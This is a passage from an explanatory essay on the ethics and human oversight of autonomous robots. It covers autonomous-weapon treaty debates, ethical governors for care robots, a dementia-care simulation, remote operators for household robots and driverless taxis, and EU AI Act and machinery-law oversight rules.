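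The American government's case against a ban resembles Arkin's. A 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service cites argues that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. In 2023, the United States also issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. By November 2024, 58 countries had endorsed it, but it is not a treaty.

The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding treaty. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict all others. Phalanx and Harpy could stay in service under such rules. A drone that recognises and attacks soldiers would be illegal, even on a front line without civilians. A weapon in which a language model chose the targets might well count as unpredictable.

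If Arkin is right, the ban on targeting people would lead to some avoidable deaths, because armies would have to use soldiers who make more mistakes. But nobody has yet shown that an autonomous weapon can recognise surrender or pick out fighters in a crowd, and governments could amend a treaty if someone did. Withdrawing the weapons would be much harder once many armies, and perhaps armed groups, had them. The Red Cross position therefore seems better for weapons that target people, but a ban on every autonomous weapon would leave ships less able to defend themselves against missiles.

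Any of these proposals would be difficult to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone like Altius whether it waits for an operator's approval. They would need access to its software, its orders and the records of its attacks, which armies are reluctant to share.

Some observers and former military officials think countries should prepare to negotiate outside the UN framework, where no single state could block a treaty. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in the 1990s and obtained the Ottawa Treaty, but as of 2017, China, Russia, the United States and 34 other countries had not joined it, according to Arkin's UNODA chapter. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the largest military powers would have the same weakness, though it could still commit the roughly 100 countries that want one.

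## Care, household and transport robots

Mistakes by home and care robots usually do less harm than mistakes by weapons, and people can often undo the harm. The person affected is often in the room and can say no, walk away or press a stop button, unlike the target of a drone attack. Exceptions include a resident with dementia who cannot object in words, and a driverless taxi, which can kill someone within seconds.

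Constant supervision is also harder to justify in a home than on a battlefield. Watching one robot around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs, and would cost $3,360 at $20 an hour. If one supervisor watched 40 robots, the weekly cost would fall to $84 per robot, but she could not watch any of them closely and would still see into 40 people's bedrooms. The off-site care worker in Ramanayake and Nallur's design intrudes much less but cannot act in time to stop the robot.

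### A governor for patients and caregivers

In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner thought the design of Arkin's military governor would also suit homes and healthcare. But they expected healthcare to need deeper ethical reasoning than applying the laws of war does, because those laws are fairly clear about what they require and forbid.

In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin adapted the governor for people with Parkinson's disease. The disease can make it hard to move the facial muscles, so patients may look blank whatever they feel. Caregivers then misread them, and the relationship suffers. The robot sits with the patient and caregiver and intervenes when their conversation goes wrong.

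The new governor, unlike the military one, has to choose something to say or do, so each rule comes with a response. Shim and Arkin took the rules from clinical manuals.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| No yelling | The patient's voice stays far above its usual level | Asks the patient to calm down |
| No foul language | The patient uses more than a set number of foul words | The same |
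| No interrupting | The patient talks over the caregiver, except to say things like "uh-huh" | The same |
| No withdrawal | The patient is silent for too long | Asks if the patient feels bad, or tells a joke |
| Stay in the session | The patient's seat is empty for too long | Asks the patient to come back |
| Safety first | The situation matches a known risk to the patient or caregiver | Says it is not safe and asks them to stop |

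To detect yelling, the robot measures the patient's average volume during the first few minutes and adds a margin. If the average were 60 decibels and the margin 15, the robot would detect yelling when the patient stayed above 75 decibels for a set time. When several rules apply at once, safety takes priority. The robot records its recent interventions so that it does not repeat one that has just failed.

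Five of the six rules apply only to the patient. A caregiver who shouts at him or rushes him breaks none of them unless someone is in danger. The rule about silence is also risky. Parkinson's often weakens the voice, so the robot could mistake a symptom for reluctance, which is the kind of misunderstanding it is supposed to prevent. The robot also treats walking out of a therapy session as a violation, although a competent adult is entitled to leave and leaving may be the clearest objection he can make.

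An occupational therapist who specialises in Parkinson's reviewed the rules and asked that safety come first and that the wording not blame patients. According to Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor*, the team then programmed a Nao robot with the governor, filmed acted scenes and interviewed people aged 60 or older about them.

*Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) reports what nine older people thought of four such scenes. They approved of the robot in the one scene where it intervened for safety. In the other three, they found it judgmental and commanding, and would have preferred it to alert the caregiver discreetly and let the caregiver deal with the problem. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, give an example of a safety intervention in which the robot warns that the patient has previously reacted badly to a medicine.

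The reactions of nine people watching actors are weak evidence, and Arkin said in an interview for Weng's *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (2017) that the team had not yet tested the governor with Parkinson's patients. But the reactions make sense, because in the medicine example the robot supplies a fact that the people in the room may have missed, while in the other scenes it tells an adult how to behave.

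A robot can also influence a conversation without criticising anyone. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* describes Kip1, a small robot that made a frightened-looking gesture when couples argued aggressively. Some couples paused or changed the subject, and the couples felt as comfortable beside it as beside a robot that did not react. The experiment did not measure whether the gesture made their arguments calmer overall.

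### Testing a design on simulated residents

Simulation can also help people make ethical decisions while they are designing a device. Schicktanz, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Assisted Ethics?*, propose this for dementia care. Their simulation shows designers, carers and patients' representatives the probable effects of a design, but people still decide whether those effects are acceptable. Winfield's consequence engine, by contrast, chooses the robot's next action.

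Dementia care is a good field for simulation because testing prototypes can distress people who may not be able to explain what is wrong. An earlier system that guided people with dementia through handwashing frightened or angered some of them.

Schicktanz and colleagues use the example of a smart watch for nursing home residents. When a resident loses her way, the watch gives her directions. If this fails several times, it calls a nurse. The designers have to decide how many failures to allow before the call.

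The simulation used the floor plan of a real nursing home and modelled residents' wrong turns on observations of eight people with mild to moderate dementia. The team ran it 1,809 times with different strategies and at first measured danger as the share of time a resident was disoriented. By this measure, calling a nurse immediately was more dangerous than waiting until five prompts had failed.

That result was wrong because the measure counted all the time a resident was disoriented as danger, even when a nurse was guiding her and she was no longer in danger. Suppose that after an immediate call she is lost and alone for one minute on average, then lost but accompanied for six. With waiting, she is alone for four minutes and accompanied for one, because the prompts often work. The original measure counts seven minutes of danger for the immediate call and five for waiting. If only the time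 alone counts, the immediate call is safer, with one minute of danger instead of four.

With the corrected measure, calling immediately was indeed safer than waiting. Having nurses but no watch was more dangerous than any strategy with a watch, because the nurses had to discover lost residents themselves. But the watch also gave the nurses more work. Waiting longer before calling gave them more time for other care but left residents wandering alone for longer.

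The simulation cannot determine how many minutes of a nurse's time it is worth spending to prevent a minute of wandering. People with dementia disagree about such trade-offs. Schicktanz and colleagues found that some wanted directions but did not want the device to inform anyone else, while others accepted any technology that kept them from getting lost and relieved their caregivers. *Towards Measuring “Ethicality” of an Intelligent Assistive System* (2023) therefore scores a device against a range of preferences instead of looking for one correct set of values.

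Schicktanz and colleagues say their model is too simple to settle the design of a real watch. The model also assumes that a resident's preferences stay the same as her dementia progresses. The most useful finding was that the original measure was faulty, but the team noticed this only because it produced an absurd result. A smaller error might have gone unnoticed. A care robot using that measure would have left residents wandering alone for longer, because the measure scored this as safer.

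### What a care robot can decide

A care robot should be able to make some decisions alone, but others need a person. The table groups the decisions by how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it.

| Decision | Harm if it is wrong | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Remind the resident again | Annoyance | The robot, up to a set number of reminders |
| Wait before reminding again | A late dose | The robot, within limits set by a physician |
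| Warn about a recorded drug reaction | A short delay | The robot |
| Disclose private information | Loss of privacy that nobody can reverse | A person, except in an emergency or as the resident agreed beforehand |
| Override a refusal | Loss of autonomy, and possibly injury | A person |
| Restrain the resident or lock a door | Loss of liberty, and possibly injury | A person who is present |

The Andersons' reminder robot largely fits this division. E-mailing its overseer discloses information about the resident, but she can agree to that in advance. Her agreement doesn't extend to telling her daughter, even if the daughter pays for the robot. If the resident is unconscious on the floor, however, the robot should call for help without asking anyone.

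A person needs to make the decision to override a refusal, partly because even experts disagree about when overriding is right. Winfield and colleagues report a test in which five ethicists judged decisions by the Andersons' software in several domains. Agreement ranged from 75% to 100%, and the ethicists disagreed most about whether to accept a patient's decision about treatment or try to change it. Occasional mistakes on this question are acceptable only if the robot uses persuasion rather than force.

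Restraint also takes away people's ability to object, which is one of the main reasons for trusting robots in care. Schicktanz and colleagues mention systems that might lock doors depending on a resident's perceived cognitive state. If such a system misjudged a resident, she could not correct it by walking out. A locked door could also trap her in a fire.

Which decisions can be left to the robot still depends on what it can perceive. A robot that cannot tell sleep from unconsciousness, for example, should not decide by itself whether to wait. Winfield and colleagues point out that a frail person is at greater risk than a fit one, and that a nurse's presence also changes the situation. They knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in laboratories and with very limited ethics.

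### Remote operators in the home

Some household robots rely heavily on human operators. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. When NEO can't do a chore on its own, its owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee looks through its cameras and controls its body. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, a person controlled everything she saw it do.

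During such a session, the operator makes the robot's choices rather than only approving them. The operator can recognise that a glass is cracked or that a child is about to grab the robot's arm. 1X can also use recordings of the sessions to train NEO to do the chores by itself. The company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told Stern that early customers would have to accept this arrangement because the company needed data from real homes.

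1X said that operators would connect only with the owner's permission, that owners could declare parts of the home off limits, and that software could blur people in the video. But the owner cannot consent for a guest, a cleaner or a teenage son. Blurring also hides things the operator may need to see, such as whether someone is frightened or in pain. A sensible compromise would keep people blurred while the robot folds laundry and forbid remote chores that involve touching anyone.

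The privacy risk continues after the operator disconnects if the company keeps recordings. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner took pictures inside homes, including one of a woman on the toilet. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that contract workers who labelled the pictures had posted some online. iRobot said the testers had agreed to share data, but they probably did not expect the pictures to be posted online. A company can reduce this risk by not keeping recordings, though it then loses the training data.

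Onboard ethical reasoning could make remote help less intrusive by making it rarer. Suppose a robot performs 200 actions a day, checks each against a constitution and asks a person about 2% of them. It would send out four scenes a day instead of a continuous video. Each question would still show a stranger part of the home, so designers should count the loss of privacy against asking when they set the threshold for deferral.

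NEO also has simpler limits. Børnich said it would not handle anything hot, heavy or sharp. This rule excludes some useful chores, including most cooking, but protects people even when both the robot and its operator misjudge a situation.

### When a driverless taxi asks for help

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, also uses remote staff, but they do not normally drive the cars. The company explained in May 2024 that a car can send a question to a remote worker when it encounters something confusing, such as traffic cones that seem to close the wrong lane. The worker sees the view from the car's cameras and answers the question or suggests a path. The car's software takes the answer into account but makes the final driving decision.

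This reverses the usual arrangement in which a machine recommends and a person decides, because a person would take too long. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres in two seconds, so it cannot wait for someone to look at a video before it brakes. Remote staff can help a car that has already stopped or slowed down, but they cannot prevent most collisions.

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. If each worker helps one car at a time, at most about 2.3% of the fleet can be receiving help at once. The real share is probably lower, because workers need some idle time to answer quickly.

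A small staff is enough only if the cars do not all need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm this. The number of requests rose sharply, answers took longer, and some cars stood still in the streets. Suppose 70 workers each take 30 seconds per request. Together they can answer 140 requests a minute, so if 800 cars send one at the same moment, the last car waits almost six minutes.

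Waymo said afterwards that it would change the confirmation process, which it had introduced out of caution. The change seems right for dark traffic lights, because the cars' software already included the correct rule. Stopping to ask a human can also be dangerous, since a row of stationary cars can block a fire engine.

### What keeps driverless taxis safe

Driverless taxis have a better safety record than most of the robots in this field. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company calculated that they had 91% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had in the same areas. The distance was too short for a reliable comparison of deaths alone. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so one would expect only one or two deaths over that distance even with human drivers.

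This safety seems to come mainly from sensors that cover every direction, software that predicts how others will move, cautious speeds, and limits on where the cars operate. Little of it seems to come from explicit ethical reasoning, so in Moor's terms the cars are closer to implicit than to explicit ethical agents. Their engineers make ethical choices at design time, such as how much delay to accept in order to reduce a pedestrian's risk.

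In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo, the car braked from 17 miles an hour to less than 6, and the child had minor injuries. Braking was obviously right, and only a lower speed beforehand was likely to have helped further, so there was no dilemma for an ethical program to solve.

An accident involving a Cruise car shows how an engineering limit can fail. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed its rule to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a safe response to a crash, but here the car should have stayed where it was. An ethical governor with a rule against moving while someone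 is under the car would have helped only if the software had detected her there.

Self-driving cars sometimes break clear rules. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Everyone agrees that a car should wait for children who may be crossing, so the problem was not the car's ethics. More testing around school buses would probably protect children more than a better theory of how to weigh their lives.

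### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires manufacturers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the system's output, and stop it safely. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

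Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. Oversight has to match the system's risk, autonomy and context, so a person on the loop may be enough for a robot that gives reminders. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the article has no similar requirement for care robots.

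These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for stand-alone systems and for AI in regulated products, but machinery and cars are handled separately.

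| AI system | Example | How human oversight applies |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk system | Software that decides who gets an essential service | Article 14, from 2 December 2027 |
| AI in most regulated products | A high-risk care robot that is a medical device | Article 14, from 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | A household robot with a high-risk safety function | Through the Machinery Regulation, from 2 August 2028 |
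| AI in cars | A driverless taxi | Through vehicle law |

Not every AI program in a robot is high-risk. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Programs meant solely for user assistance or convenience do not count. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that software can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger someone's health. A program that decides whether to report a missed heart medicine should therefore count as a safety component, even if its manufacturer describes it as a medicine reminder meant for convenience.

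The delay could also leave older systems permanently outside the rules, because systems already on the market generally have to comply only if someone significantly modifies them later (Soares, 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, called this "a loophole". A care home that buys a robot shortly before the deadline could use it for years without Article 14's protection, so it should ask for equivalent oversight in the contract.

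### Machinery law and ISO 13482

Most household robots are machines, so the Machinery Regulation matters more for them than the AI Act. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions. It requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to stay within their defined task and movement space, and to let people correct them at all times to keep them safe. It also provides for a supervisor who can stop autonomous mobile machines from a distance. These requirements resemble van Wynsberghe and Robbins's proposal to restrict a robot's setting instead of giving the robot ethics.

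The omnibus requires the European Commission to add the AI Act's main high-risk rules to the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). They come from the section of the Act that contains Article 14, so they should include human oversight. Until the Commission adds them, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that their machines comply (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*). A 2026 assessment by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy says that the new rules must also cover monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Such reports could help measure how often robots in real homes make dangerous mistakes.

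ISO 13482 is a voluntary international safety standard. The 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, devices that help people move, and robots that carry people. The draft of a new edition extends the standard to service robots in general. The 2014 edition treats wrong autonomous decisions as a hazard, alongside others such as collisions. Manufacturers can reduce the risk by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting the harm a wrong one can do, as NEO's rule against hot, heavy and sharp objects does.

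The two EU laws and ISO 13482 do not let a robot's ethical reasoning replace a human where they require one. Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", which a program cannot be. But all three allow a robot to take some actions without approval, and a built-in ethical check could help make this safe enough. For example, if a manufacturer showed that a governor reliably stops a robot from handing over a medicine to which the patient is allergic, a nurse might not have to approve every dose. Under Article 14, someone would still have to be able to overrule the robot and switch it off.
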